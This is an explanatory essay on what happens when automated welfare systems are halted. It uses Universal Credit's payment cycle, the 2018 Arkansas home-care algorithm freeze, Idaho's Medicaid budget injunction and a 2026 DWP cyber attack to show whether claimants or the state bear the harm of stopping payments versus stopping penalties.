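# Stopping payments versus stopping penalties in automated welfare systems: who bears the harm of a halt

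## What a benefits system does, and what stops when it is halted

Automated welfare systems are the software governments use to run social security, which includes pensions, unemployment and disability benefits, help with rent, and care at home. The software takes in applications, works out who qualifies and for how much, and sends money to bank accounts. It also carries out adverse actions, meaning decisions that take something from a claimant: a refusal, reduction, suspension, cancellation, sanction, debt or deduction.

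Sometimes the software goes wrong, and an official or a court orders it to stop. The consequences depend heavily on which part stops. Halting debt collection leaves claimants with a little more money this month and the state with a little less, while halting payments may leave claimants with nothing to live on. An order to "switch the system off" covers both, so it helps to distinguish its parts first.

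Benefits systems have much the same parts everywhere. World Bank course material for officials who run social protection programmes describes a similar "delivery chain" behind all benefits and services, and a World Bank brief (2025) traces it from outreach and registration to delivery and case management. Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit for people of working age, is a convenient example because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publishes much of the guidance its staff follow.

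### One claimant's path through the system

Joan Pickering, an invented claimant, is 52, rents a flat in Leeds and has just lost most of her hours in a school kitchen. On 3 March she fills in the online form. Taking the claim is the system's first function, and it matters mainly because it sets the claim date, from which entitlement usually runs. If the form is down, applicants can ask for most British benefits to be backdated, but Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* lists three disability benefits that can't be: Personal Independence Payment, Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance. People can still claim those by phone.

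The next step is the eligibility assessment, which determines whether a person qualifies and for how much money or care. Joan's assessment depends on her income and savings. For a disabled person who needs help at home, it may depend on what she can do on her own, and the result may be a number of care hours.

The award calculation then turns Joan's circumstances into a sum for a particular month. Universal Credit repeats this step for each monthly period, which the government's page *How you're paid* calls an assessment period. The money usually arrives seven days after the period ends. Joan's first period runs from 3 March to 2 April, so she can expect her first payment around 9 April. Citizens Advice's *How Universal Credit is paid* gives the example of a claim made on 8 November, with a first payment around 14 December. This wait of about five weeks is part of the system's normal design.

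Joan can ask for an advance to cover it. According to *Understanding Universal Credit payments*, by the disability charity Scope, an advance can be as much as the first monthly payment, and the claimant repays it over 24 months. If Joan's award is £900 a month and she borrows all of it, she owes the state £900 without anyone having made a mistake, and repays £37.50 a month for two years.

The payment run is the scheduled step that turns awards into bank transfers. It needs only a list of names, accounts and amounts, so in principle it can keep using last month's list while the assessment or the calculation is not running.

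Once Joan's claim is approved, the system checks for fraud and changes in her circumstances. It may compare her reported earnings with other records or ask her for bank statements. If officials doubt her entitlement, they can suspend the award. Social Security Scotland's *Suspension of assistance* defines a suspension as temporarily not making payments to which the person is entitled. It lists the purposes as getting the person to engage with the agency and reducing the risks of overpayment and financial abuse. The claim stays open during a suspension. In evidence quoted in papers from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, an official told a parliamentary committee that staff usually try to clear the inquiry first, and suspend payment if the claimant does not respond.

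For the older British benefits, DWP's *Suspension and termination guide* sets conditions on the power to suspend payments. Officers can suspend a jobseeker's benefit if an investigator sees him running a market stall, but not if the only evidence is an anonymous letter alleging that he works there. They should suspend only the part of an award that is in doubt. They should not suspend at all if hardship would result, unless the doubt is about whether a jobseeker is available for work. Claimants cannot appeal against a suspension, but they can ask for the decision to be changed or, in the end, go to court.

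A cancellation ends the claim, and a suspension can turn into one fairly quickly. Under regulation 47 of the rules that govern Universal Credit decisions, *Termination for failure to furnish information or evidence* (2013), the DWP must end entitlement if it has suspended an award in full and the claimant has failed for more than a month to supply the information it required. The cancellation takes effect from the date of the suspension, so the claimant is not paid for the weeks in between. During a halt, if a fault stops staff from reading claimants' replies while an automatic one-month timer keeps running, the software could cancel the claims of people who answered on time. In some circumstances, Services Australia, which runs Australia's payments, can restore a suspended or cancelled disability pension without a new claim.

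When a suspension ends in the claimant's favour, the agency owes her the payments it withheld, known as back pay or, in British guidance, arrears. Social Security Scotland's *Adult Disability Payment decision making guide* gives the example of a claimant whose appointee, the person who managed her benefit, could no longer act. Officials suspended payment on 24 May and found a replacement on 16 June. She had qualified throughout, so they owed her the full amount for that period.

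A sanction is a penalty for breaking a condition of the benefit, such as missing an appointment at the jobcentre. The claimant loses the money for good unless she overturns the decision. A suspension can look identical on payday, but it is followed by back pay. In *Suspension of award due to non-engagement*, a thread on the advisers' forum Rightsnet, one adviser described a couple of cases in which clients' whole award, rent included, stopped when they missed appointments and was then paid for the missing period once they re-engaged.

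Suppose the system later concludes that Joan received more than she was entitled to. The excess is an overpayment, and working it out is the debt calculation. The legal advice site Advicenow separates this into three decisions. Officials revise her entitlement, subtract it from what she received, and then decide whether they can ask for the difference back. For Universal Credit, they nearly always can. DWP's *Overpayments* guidance treats any payment above entitlement as recoverable, even if official error was the only cause. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG, 2026) explains that, for older benefits, the DWP cannot normally recover an overpayment that resulted solely from its own mistake.

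The last function is debt recovery. According to Turn2us' *Overpayments under the Universal Credit system*, overpayments can be recovered through deductions from current benefit, from arrears owed to the claimant or from wages, and through court orders. Shelter's *Recovery of universal credit overpayments* puts the legal ceiling on deductions from Universal Credit at 40 per cent of the standard allowance (the basic part of the award before additions such as rent) and the current policy limit at 15 per cent. The same system also collects advances and hardship payments, which DWP's *Benefit overpayment recovery* (2017) covers alongside overpayments. Halting debt recovery because some debts are wrong will probably halt the repayment of undisputed loans too.

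### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is a control that stops an automated process when a warning sign crosses a set limit, or when an official or court orders it. Software engineers took the name from the electrical device, and circuit breakers are now a standard way to stop a failing process. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits the engineer Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularising the idea. The original problem was that when one program calls another that has stopped responding, unanswered calls pile up until the first program fails too.

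The breaker sits between the two programs and has three states, whose names follow electrical usage and so sound backwards to most people. A closed breaker lets calls through as normal, just as a closed circuit lets current flow, and counts failures. When the count reaches a threshold, called the trip condition, the breaker opens. Every further call then gets an immediate error, and the protected operation does not run. After a waiting period, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes and the count returns to zero. Otherwise, the wait begins again.

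Fowler's demonstration code trips after five failures and waits a tenth of a second. Real breakers are more refined. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts only failures within a given period, and Fowler suggests that a breaker might trip at a 50 per cent failure rate, or after ten timeouts but only three failed connections. He also wants operations staff to be able to trip and reset breakers by hand.

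Nygard's description of the circuit breaker, which the blogger Romain quotes, covers a system's internal operations as well as calls between computers, so a payment run or a program that issues debt letters would qualify. Timeouts are easy to count, but benefits software logs a wrong decision as a completed task, just as it logs a right one. A breaker on a welfare system therefore needs some other warning sign, perhaps the share of decisions that tribunals overturn or a sudden jump in the number of cancellations. The half-open state is easier to adapt. The agency runs a small batch of real cases and has staff check each result before it lets the rest through.

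Fowler leaves the designer of the calling program to decide what happens to the work the breaker has stopped, and offers two fallbacks. A shop can queue a credit card authorisation and deal with it later. A website that cannot fetch fresh data can show stale data, if that is good enough.

Both fallbacks have a counterpart in welfare. The default state is what happens to each claimant's case while the circuit breaker has stopped the process. Under a stop-paying default, claimants wait in a queue and receive no money until somebody has checked their case. Under a keep-paying default, existing awards continue while engineers or officials examine the fault. The simplest way to do that is to use stale data as a stopgap, by repeating the last-paid amount (the most recent award accepted as valid) and correcting it later.

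Calling a welfare system "fail-safe" doesn't tell the reader what it will do unless the description also says whose safety is at stake. Engineers often use the term for a good default, meaning that equipment falls into its least harmful condition when it breaks down. Locksmiths call an electric door lock fail-safe if it releases when the power goes out, and fail-secure if it stays locked. In a museum fire, a lock that releases lets visitors escape but can also let thieves reach the paintings. Similarly, a payment run that stops at the first sign of error is safe for the treasury, which cannot overpay anyone while the run is stopped, but dangerous for Joan, whose rent is due.

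### Who loses what, and how soon

The table applies this to a benefit that works roughly like Universal Credit, with care services added where they behave differently. It assumes one function stops and the others carry on. The timings are rough and follow from the order of the steps.

| Function | What stops | Who bears the first loss | How fast the loss arrives | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
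| Taking the claim | New applications | People not yet on the benefit | Cash goes missing about five weeks later, when the first payment would have come | Good where the rules allow backdating |
| Eligibility assessment | Decisions on new claims; reassessments | New applicants, then current claimants whose needs have grown | Days to weeks | Back pay can replace money, but not months of missing care |
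| Award calculation | Fresh monthly amounts | Claimants whose income has fallen; the state where income has risen | Next payment date | Back pay in one direction, a debt in the other |
| Payment run | Every transfer | All claimants due money, and soon their landlords | The same day | Back pay restores the sum, but not a lost tenancy or the interest on a loan |
| Checks for changes and fraud | New inquiries and suspensions | The state | Gradually, over weeks | Partial; money paid to a fraudster may be gone |
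| Sanctions | New penalties | The state | Next payment date | Good, if the law lets officials decide the cases later |
| Debt calculation | New debts | The state | Months, since no cash moves until recovery starts | Good, while records survive |
| Debt recovery | Deductions and collection | The state | Next payment date | Good; the debt remains and collection can resume |

The first four functions bring money to claimants, and the last four protect or retrieve the state's money. When one of the first four stops, the loss falls mainly on claimants. It can arrive within hours, and back pay repairs only part of it. Stopping one of the last four costs the state money, but usually more slowly, and often the state can still collect the money later. Claimants can also absorb less. A missed £900 is most of what Joan has for the month, while the DWP loses almost nothing if a £60 deduction arrives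 in September instead of June. This asymmetry between stopping payments and stopping penalties is weakest in the row on checks, because organised fraud can move a lot of money out of reach quickly.

The first of two complications to this asymmetry is that a halt can affect current claimants and new applicants differently. The agency can repeat Joan's last payment, but it has no earlier payment to repeat for her neighbour, who applied yesterday. British procedure makes the same distinction. Under the DWP guide, officers can suspend payment only once there is an award. On a new claim they can merely "stay" the decision, which leaves the applicant waiting, though here too they should decide and pay if waiting would cause hardship. Continuing payments by default therefore helps current claimants but does nothing for new applicants, as a backlog of home care applicants in Arkansas showed. Britain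 saw the same problem in November 2026, when DWP took online services down after a cyber incident but made regular payments as normal (DWP 2026).

Repeating the last payment can also leave a claimant in debt. Suppose Joan's hours recover in June and her true entitlement drops from £900 to £750, but the award calculation is halted for three months and the DWP repeats the last-paid amount. She is overpaid £450. Universal Credit overpayments are recoverable whoever caused them, so she must repay all of it, even if she reported the change on the day. With a standard allowance of, say, £400, deductions at the 15 per cent policy limit take £60 a month, and she is still repaying in the eighth month. At the legal ceiling of 40 per cent, she would lose £160 a month and finish repaying in the third.

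A stop-paying default would have left her without £2,250 over the same three months, though she would have received it later as back pay, so continued payment still looks much better for her. But the £450 overpayment is a loan she did not ask for, and she may well have spent it before anyone told her she owed it. The harm to her depends more on the recovery rules than on the circuit breaker. Under the older British benefits, where official error normally bars recovery, the state would have absorbed the £450 if the error was wholly its own.

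## Stopping an eligibility assessment: home care in Arkansas

Back pay cannot make up for missed care, because help with washing or dressing cannot be given after the day it was needed. In May 2018 a judge in Arkansas stopped the software that decided how much home care disabled people received, and for most of the next five months the state awarded no hours to anyone new. People already on the programme seem to have kept their existing hours.

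### How the tool set care hours

The programme, ARChoices, pays for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing for people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. It served about 8,800 people in 2018. It is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, which states run and the federal government helps to fund. It is separate from the work requirement that Arkansas attached to Medicaid for other adults. A state needs federal permission, called a waiver, to spend Medicaid money on this kind of home care, and must keep to the waiver's terms.

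According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS), the state decided eligibility with a paper form before 2013 and with an electronic assessment called ArPath after that. Nurses still used their own judgement to decide how many hours of care each person got. In January 2016 DHS merged ElderChoices, for people aged 65 and over, and Alternatives for Adults with Physical Disabilities, for younger people, into ARChoices. It also began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to set hours. The algorithm used a nurse's answers about the person's needs and the person's diagnoses to place them in a "resource utilization group", or RUG, which determined their weekly hours.

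*Judge*, a May 2018 news report by Davis, describes the change using figures from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the organisation that took DHS to court. Under the old programmes, an elderly person could receive up to about 48 hours of care a week and a younger person up to 56. The algorithm limited most people to fewer than 40 hours but allowed more for those who met special criteria, such as depending on a breathing machine. By November 2016, one person had qualified for the maximum of 81 hours, 158 people for 46, and everyone else assessed for 37 or fewer.

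Among the recipients assessed by May 2016, 47 per cent lost hours of care, 43 per cent gained hours and 10 per cent stayed the same. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid attorney who brought the case, later told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the formula had cut most recipients from about eight hours a day to about five. That is hard to reconcile with Legal Aid's own count, in which fewer than half lost hours. Eight hours a day is 56 a week, the old ceiling for younger recipients, so he may have been describing the most severely disabled. The people who sued were among the worst affected. They alleged an average cut of 43 per cent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

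Switching off an algorithm that raises home care hours for two people in five stops those increases as well as the cuts. The increases are easy to overlook because nobody sues over them.

### Five months without assessments

The first court order in the case covered only the seven plaintiffs, and DHS kept using the algorithm for everyone else. In February 2017, Judge Wendell Griffen of the Pulaski County Circuit Court temporarily barred DHS from reassessing the plaintiffs and reducing their hours under the new system. The state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order that November, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*.

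On 14 May 2018 Griffen barred DHS from using the algorithm for anyone in the state until it had properly adopted a rule. Arkansas agencies must normally give at least 30 days' public notice of a new rule and allow comments. Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that the judge found that DHS's notice about ARChoices did not mention the new method of allocating hours, and that DHS had written to participants promising "the same services". Because the fault was procedural, DHS could lawfully bring back the same algorithm once it had consulted the public.

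DHS first tried a quicker route, an emergency rule. State law lets an agency adopt one without notice, for up to 120 days, if there is an imminent peril to public health, safety or welfare, or if federal law requires it. The Legislative Council, a panel of lawmakers that meets between sessions, approved the DHS rule that week, and it took effect on Friday 18 May. Griffen suspended it the following Monday. On Wednesday 23 May he found DHS in contempt of court and called the rule a response to "a manufactured emergency".

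The state's Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two in April 2019, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The decision came half a year too late to affect the freeze. The majority held that DHS had complied with the May order by adopting the emergency rule, while the dissenters thought it had got round the order by going to the legislature.

Without a rule in force, DHS stopped awarding hours of care to new applicants and reassessing existing recipients each year. When the contempt hearing took place, it was about to publish a permanent rule, which it expected to take effect in September. It then dropped the plan, citing remarks Griffen had made at the hearing, and in June it asked him whether it could start again. It held five public hearings in July, a legislative panel approved the rule in September, and Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October. Dropping the plan therefore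 probably added only a few weeks to the delay. Even on DHS's original timetable, applicants would have waited more than three months while the state carried out the consultation it should have held before it began using the algorithm in January 2016.

DHS gave the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette figures for the backlog in June, and the newspaper printed updates in September and the following April.

| Date in 2018 | Applicants without an award of hours | Recipients overdue for reassessment |
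|---|---|---|
| 11 June | 870 | 1,360 |
| 31 August | 1,869 | 2,411 |
| 8 October | almost 2,400 | more than 2,800 |

By October the queue of applicants was more than a quarter the size of the whole programme. The freeze probably didn't cause all of it. Between 11 June and 31 August the queue grew by about 12 people a day. At that pace the first four weeks of the ban would have added about 350 applicants, so perhaps 500 of the 870 were already waiting when Griffen ruled. By the same arithmetic, about 1,000 reassessments were probably already overdue.

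DHS's web page partly supports this. There, DHS blames the February 2017 order only for the named plaintiffs' missed assessments. It says others may have gone without assessments for reasons unrelated to the case, for example because the client had died or staff could not find them. But the page covers the period up to 25 June 2018, and by then DHS was also telling reporters that Griffen's rulings had left it unable to enrol anyone.

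### Who kept their care and who got none

Existing recipients probably continued to receive the hours they had last been awarded. DHS could not run the algorithm, so it could not use it to cut anyone's hours. In June it was still waiting for federal officials to say whether it could keep serving people whose annual assessment was overdue. Reports from September and the following April still describe those people as enrolled, and mention nobody who lost care because of a missed assessment.

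But the algorithm had set those hours for many of them. DHS's summary of the May ruling mentions a ban on using the tool but no duty to restore hours already cut. A woman who went from 56 hours a week to 37 in 2016 would have stayed at 37 throughout the freeze, protected from another cut but still subject to the disputed one. If her condition got worse that summer, she presumably could not get more hours, because DHS was not doing reassessments.

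Applicants had no previous award to repeat. Luke Mattingly, who ran a care agency for older people in central Arkansas, agreed with the algorithm's critics that the cuts had been wrong. But he told the Democrat-Gazette that the freeze was keeping elderly people from the help they needed to live at home instead of in nursing homes. Even 30 hours, he argued, would make a big difference to somebody who had none. The ban lasted 21 weeks. Somebody who would have qualified for 30 hours a week when it began missed 630 hours of care, and may have had to move into a nursing home or rely on relatives. The woman whose care was cut from 56 hours a week to 37 would lose 399 hours over the same length of time, but she still had a carer coming to the house.

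The waiting list also helped to bring the algorithm back. In September 2018, four months after existing recipients had won the halt, disabled recipients told legislators that the algorithm had reduced their care to inadequate levels. The public health committees of both houses recommended against approving the new rule. State officials argued that approval would let them start serving more than 1,800 people on the waiting list, whom the halt had shut out. The rules subcommittee let the rule through without objection, though one of its chairmen said that RUGs was "not the system we want".

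### Could nurses have set the hours?

DHS and Legal Aid disagreed about whether anyone needed to be shut out. DHS contended that the federal waiver required the algorithm, so returning to nurses' discretion would breach the waiver and the state could lose federal money, which paid for about 70 per cent of the programme. De Liban replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm. He pointed out that before 2016 DHS had used an electronic assessment and still let nurses decide the hours.

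When the freeze began, DHS had not shown that its reading was right. Griffen noted on 23 May that no DHS official had testified to trying to check with the federal government, and Chief Justice Dan Kemp made a similar point in his dissent the following year. On 12 June, George Failla of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that approves waivers, wrote in an email that CMS had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban objected that Failla was answering a "very short and slanted" letter from the state's Medicaid director and might not have known all the facts.

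Both men could be right, because De Liban was talking about the regulations that apply to every state and Failla was talking about the terms of one waiver. DHS says CMS had approved that waiver on the understanding that an objective tool would allocate the hours. Failla's written refusal is stronger evidence than De Liban's inference from past practice about whether nurses could go back to setting hours in the summer of 2018 without risking the federal money. In July Legal Aid filed a second lawsuit, asking Griffen to order a return to nurses' discretion, but the October rule brought the algorithm back before that happened.

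The refusal still does not explain why DHS had no other method to use. CMS objected to discretion and might have accepted a different objective method. DHS was working on one, which it started using in January 2019. If a second approved method had been ready in May 2018, DHS could have kept making new awards despite the ban on the first. The new assessment also led to disputes, and by April Legal Aid had heard from about 30 people who had lost eligibility under it, some because their needs were too extensive and others because their needs were not extensive enough.

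Another question is whether nurses could have coped with the work in 2018. Griffen ordered DHS to publish the number of people nurses had assessed for attendant care, the help at issue, in each month before 2016. DHS posted counts for 2005 to 2015, which show that nurses had been doing the job for more than a decade. But the counts are a poor guide to what nurses could have managed in 2018. Before the merger, only the programme for younger adults offered attendant care, so the counts leave out elderly people who received similar services under ElderChoices.

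Reassessing 8,800 people a year takes roughly 730 visits a month, and the growth of the queue suggests about 370 more for applicants. Nurses also had to make these visits when the algorithm was in use, because it replaced only the last step, turning the answers into a number of hours. DHS never seems to have argued that it was short of nurses, and throughout it gave the lack of an approved method as the obstacle.

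### Idaho's narrower order

Idaho had a similar problem in its Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities, but its courts dealt with it differently. Each year an assessor visits the participant and fills in a form of about six pages, and software turns the answers into a budget that caps the person's services. The software starts with a fixed sum, then adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014) describes one woman's case, in which the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

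Idaho's health department had changed the formula in July 2011. The appeal judges Smith and Clifton (2015) record in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the fixed sum had previously been $54,965.65, and that the department had also dropped some variables, including whether a person needed help with mobility. Many budgets fell that autumn. The letters announcing the cuts gave the new budget but no reason for the change.

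Twelve participants sued in January 2012. The court opinions confirm in substance the usual account that an injunction, a court order forbidding certain conduct, then held budgets at their earlier levels. Both sides agreed to an injunction for the plaintiffs in March 2012, and two years later the court extended it to the whole programme of about 3,600 people. It barred Idaho from reducing anyone's services below the support plan they had before 1 July 2011 until the state had sent them an adequate notice, approved by the court, and offered a fair hearing. Smith and Clifton upheld the extension.

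The court later clarified that the injunction still allowed Idaho to refuse services to a person it found no longer eligible. The injunction also did not make up for services already lost, because the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution generally prevents federal courts from making states pay for past harm. Participants outside the original lawsuits could have lost services in late 2011 and waited until spring 2014 for the order to cover them. One of the original plaintiffs was a 46-year-old woman with an assessed functional age under two. Therapy had raised her functional age for the first time in years, and the budget cut would have ended the therapy. Paying for the missed sessions three years later would not have restored any skills she lost in the meantime.

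Griffen's order of May 2018 stopped the assessment tool, whereas the Idaho injunction stopped only budget reductions, so assessors could keep using the tool to set newcomers' budgets. The injunction formally covered applicants too, but they had no plan from before July 2011 for it to preserve. Later terms brought them closer to equal treatment. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, a person's budget stays at the highest level they have received on or since 1 July 2011, so a newcomer's first budget becomes the minimum for later ones.

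That first budget might well be too low. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Judge Lynn Winmill found the tool so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. Analysts had started with 3,512 participants' records but could use only 733 to build it. Idaho officials estimated that it gave up to 10 or 15 per cent of participants an inadequate budget. Before Idaho abolished reconsideration, in which staff reviewed the tool's figure, 62 per cent of reviews had ended in a higher budget. People who seek a review probably have worse figures than most, so that percentage can't be applied to everyone. Still, a newcomer in Idaho whose budget was too small had some care while they appealed, whereas an applicant in Arkansas in July 2018 had none.

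An Arkansas court had already issued the narrower kind of order in February 2017, for the seven plaintiffs. If Griffen had extended it to all 8,800 recipients, DHS could have used the algorithm for first awards and increases without changing anyone else's hours. That would almost certainly have been better for claimants than the freeze. But it would have been legally awkward, because Griffen had found that DHS never validly adopted the algorithm, and that objection applies to first awards as much as to cuts. In Idaho, the plaintiffs complained that the state had reduced their services without explaining why, so an order against unexplained reductions followed naturally.

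Idaho's approach cost the state money. Its health department estimated that restoring the whole group's budgets would cost $16.4 million, or about $4,500 a person. In the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*, the plaintiffs' lawyers put the restored assistance at about $30 million a year. The figures come from opposing sides and may not measure the same thing, but either is large for a programme of this size.

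The stopgap has also lasted far longer than anyone intended. While the case was in court, Idaho followed legal advice to stop testing and improving the tool. It then agreed in a settlement to build a new one. In October 2016 Winmill thought this might take two years, with existing budgets staying in place meanwhile, Courthouse News reported. The court later set a deadline of June 2022, which Idaho missed. Winmill held the health department in contempt in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), though he accepted that it had made serious efforts. In one setback, the publisher of its chosen assessment refused to let participants see the user's manual, then stopped working with Idaho after the court ruled that they could. The state was still choosing a replacement in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update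 on assessment tool* (2025).

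## Stopping the systems behind payments: Universal Credit outages

The Arkansas order stopped the step that creates an award, but a computer failure at a benefits agency can affect any step, and the public often hears only that the system is down. On the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, Britain's DWP detected a cyber attack and took down the websites people use to claim and manage benefits and pensions. Universal Credit claimants could not open their accounts for most of a week. But there is no good evidence that the attack stopped anyone's regular payment, and the monthly payment cycle largely explains why.

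### How a month's payment reaches the bank

Joan Pickering's assessment period closes on the 2nd of each month. By November 2026 she takes home £400 a month from the school kitchen. Her employer reports each wage payment to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, on or before payday, and HMRC passes the figure to the DWP. When the period closes, the software adds up the wages reported during it and takes 55p off her maximum award for every pound. Joan's maximum is £1,120, so her wages reduce her award by £220, to £900.

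Joan's payment is due on the 9th. The DWP makes most of its payments through Bacs, a bank transfer system that takes three working days. It sends a file of payments on the first day, the banks process the file on the second, and the money reaches claimants' accounts on the third. The table gives her dates for the period that ended on 2 December 2026, assuming the DWP sends the file as late as Bacs allows.

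| Step | Joan's date | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Employer reports her wages to HMRC | 27 November | The award is too high this month, and perhaps too low next month |
| Assessment period closes and the software calculates the award | 2 to 7 December | Nothing, if engineers fix it by the 7th; after that, no new award to pay |
| DWP sends the payment file | 7 December | Joan gets her money late |
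| Banks process the file | 8 December | Joan gets her money late |
| Money reaches her account | 9 December | |
| Online account | Any time | Joan can't see her award or report a change |

A regular payment therefore stops only if the calculation, the payment file or the banks fail. The calculation also has some slack. Joan's period closes on a Wednesday and the file is due the following Monday, so a two-day fault probably won't affect her payment. Claimants paid on a Monday or Tuesday have less slack, about three days.

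When wage reports are interrupted, payments continue but the amounts are wrong. If Joan's November wage were missing from the reports, the software would count no earnings and award her £1,120. If that wage were then reported with December's, the software would count £800 and award her £680. She would receive the correct total of £1,800 over the two months, but she would need to have saved £220 from the first payment to get through the second month.

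Parents and some disabled people would lose money permanently, because they can earn a set amount in each assessment period before their award starts to fall, and that allowance goes unused in a period with no recorded wage. Four single mothers had a similar problem even when the wage reports were working. Their paydays fell close to the end of their assessment periods, so when a weekend or bank holiday moved a payday, two wages were counted in one period and none in another. PoliticsHome's *Universal Credit claimants face rigid unbending uncaring response to problems* reported their victory over the DWP in the Court of Appeal in June 2020.

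An employee whose circumstances have not changed can go a month without opening her online account and still receive her Universal Credit. But self-employed claimants have to report their own earnings each month, normally through the online journal, so losing access can lead to a late or wrong payment.

### The attack of 26 November 2026

The DWP posted its first notice just after eight on the Friday morning, describing a "cyber incident". According to Citizens Advice, the department had taken down services for nine benefits, including Universal Credit and the State Pension, as well as Tell Us Once, which families use to report a death. On Saturday the department confirmed that the incident was a deliberate attack (Pylas, 2026, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). It said it had found no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal details.

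Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on the Monday that the attack was "AI-enabled". Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham did not describe what the AI had done and that Downing Street was more cautious the same day.

The Work and Pensions Secretary, Pat McFadden, said money was still arriving because payments clear several days in advance, so anyone who had not received a payment on the Friday was probably not affected by the attack. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026), which draws mainly on British newspapers and the BBC, reports his account. Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a timeline of the press coverage, attributes a similar explanation to DWP insiders, who told the Guardian that the department would have sent Friday's payments earlier in the week.

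Advance clearance explains the payments on the first two paydays of the outage better than it explains later ones. Under the Bacs timetable, the DWP had to send the file for Friday's payments by Wednesday and the file for Monday's by Thursday, the day staff detected the attack. The file for Tuesday's payments was not due until Friday. According to Martin, payments were still going out on Tuesday 1 December. Unless the DWP works much further ahead than Bacs requires, it must have been sending new files while the public websites were down.

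It could probably do so because it got its internal systems back quickly. ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026), summarising the Guardian, reports that staff could work again on Friday, though the public websites stayed offline. So the buffer gave the department about two working days, and it needed only one to get its staff working again.

A longer internal shutdown would have been far more serious. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) quotes Guardian figures that the DWP makes about 2.5 million regular payments a day, worth about £1.3 billion. If the DWP had stopped sending files on the Friday and restarted the following Wednesday, when the Universal Credit site returned, the payments due on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday would all have been late. This would have delayed about 7.5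 million payments, worth about £3.9 billion.

Most of those payments do not depend on a fresh monthly calculation. Inquisitr reports 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants, which works out at no more than 400,000 payments per working day, or about one in six of the total. Most of the others are pensions and disability benefits, whose amounts seldom change from one payment to the next. If the award calculation had failed but the payment run had survived, the DWP could have repeated last month's amounts for these people with few errors, but Universal Credit would have been more difficult to handle this way.

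Clearing payments early also makes it harder for the DWP to correct a wrong amount or hold back a payment it has begun to suspect is fraudulent, because it has already sent the file. A longer lead time would protect claimants from longer outages, but their payments would be based on older information.

### Which payments are still in doubt

Some payments are not on the regular list, and staff have to enter them by hand. Inquisitr, again citing the Guardian's sources inside the DWP, reported that the backlog of manual payments due early the following week could reach tens of thousands, and that staff would have to process them over the weekend. Even 30,000 would be about 1 per cent of one day's regular payments. But manual payments probably include first payments and corrections of earlier mistakes, so the people waiting may already have gone without money for some time.

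Official statements did not include the number of late manual payments. Unnamed staff forecast the backlog before the weekend and may have cleared all of it in time, so the forecast does not show that tens of thousands of people went unpaid.

Some claimants reported missing payments. According to Inquisitr, the BBC understood that the DWP thought these were unrelated to the attack. *Universal Credit Website Back Online* (Carter, 2026) reported that McFadden told the Commons the same on the Monday. He may well be right, since a few payments go astray on any day. If one in 10,000 failed for ordinary reasons, 250 people a day would have cause to complain, and during a cyber attack they would naturally blame the attack.

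But McFadden was arguing from how the payment system works, and did not publish a count of missed payments. His argument is strong for Friday, when the money had already left the department, but weaker for the middle of the following week. It doesn't apply to payments that staff still had to enter by hand.

### What people could not do online

The outage could cause hardship for new applicants even before their first payment would have been due, five weeks after claiming. An applicant with no savings would normally ask for an advance, but the DWP needs a claim and proof of identity before it lends her anything. When the Universal Credit site came back on 2 December, it still could not check identity documents for new claims. Carter reports that staff had to check them by phone or in person at a jobcentre. Someone who tried to claim on 27 November could therefore have been short of money within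 days, even if the DWP later backdated her claim in full.

Existing claimants could not report changes through their journals. Universal Credit generally applies a change to the whole assessment period if the claimant reports it before the period ends. Suppose a claimant's rent rose by £60 in November and her period closed on Monday 30 November. If she reported the new rent on 3 December, the ordinary rule would raise her award only from the next period, and she would lose £60. Officials can make an exception if she had a good reason for reporting late, and a government website outage would be a very strong reason.

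Mistakes of this kind would show up only in payments made after the outage, because periods that closed between 26 November and 2 December lead to payments due between 3 and 9 December. A claimant might find out only then that her award had left out the higher rent, or that it was too high because she could not report extra earnings. In the second case she would owe the DWP the difference.

Claimants could report changes by phone, but the Universal Credit helpline normally opens only from 8am to 6pm on weekdays. According to Semblen, the DWP put 600 extra staff on its phone lines from Monday 30 November. Over the weekend before that, a claimant who used only the advertised channels could probably reach neither the website nor the helpline.

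### The department's choices

The department used a circuit breaker when it took the websites down, stopping public access but leaving the payment run on. Debbie Abrahams, chair of the Commons Work and Pensions Committee, called the decision to act "absolutely the right thing to do". By default, the department kept paying existing claimants, while people who wanted to make a claim had to wait or try the phone.

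The department also had to decide what to do about sanctions. Jobcentres expect many Universal Credit claimants to attend appointments and keep their journals up to date, and the outage made both difficult. One graduate told the Guardian she had walked to her jobcentre and back in the rain for an appointment it had cancelled. By the Sunday, *Benefit and pension services offline after DWP cyber attack* (Peters, 2026) reported in its headline that there would be no benefit cuts for missed appointments.

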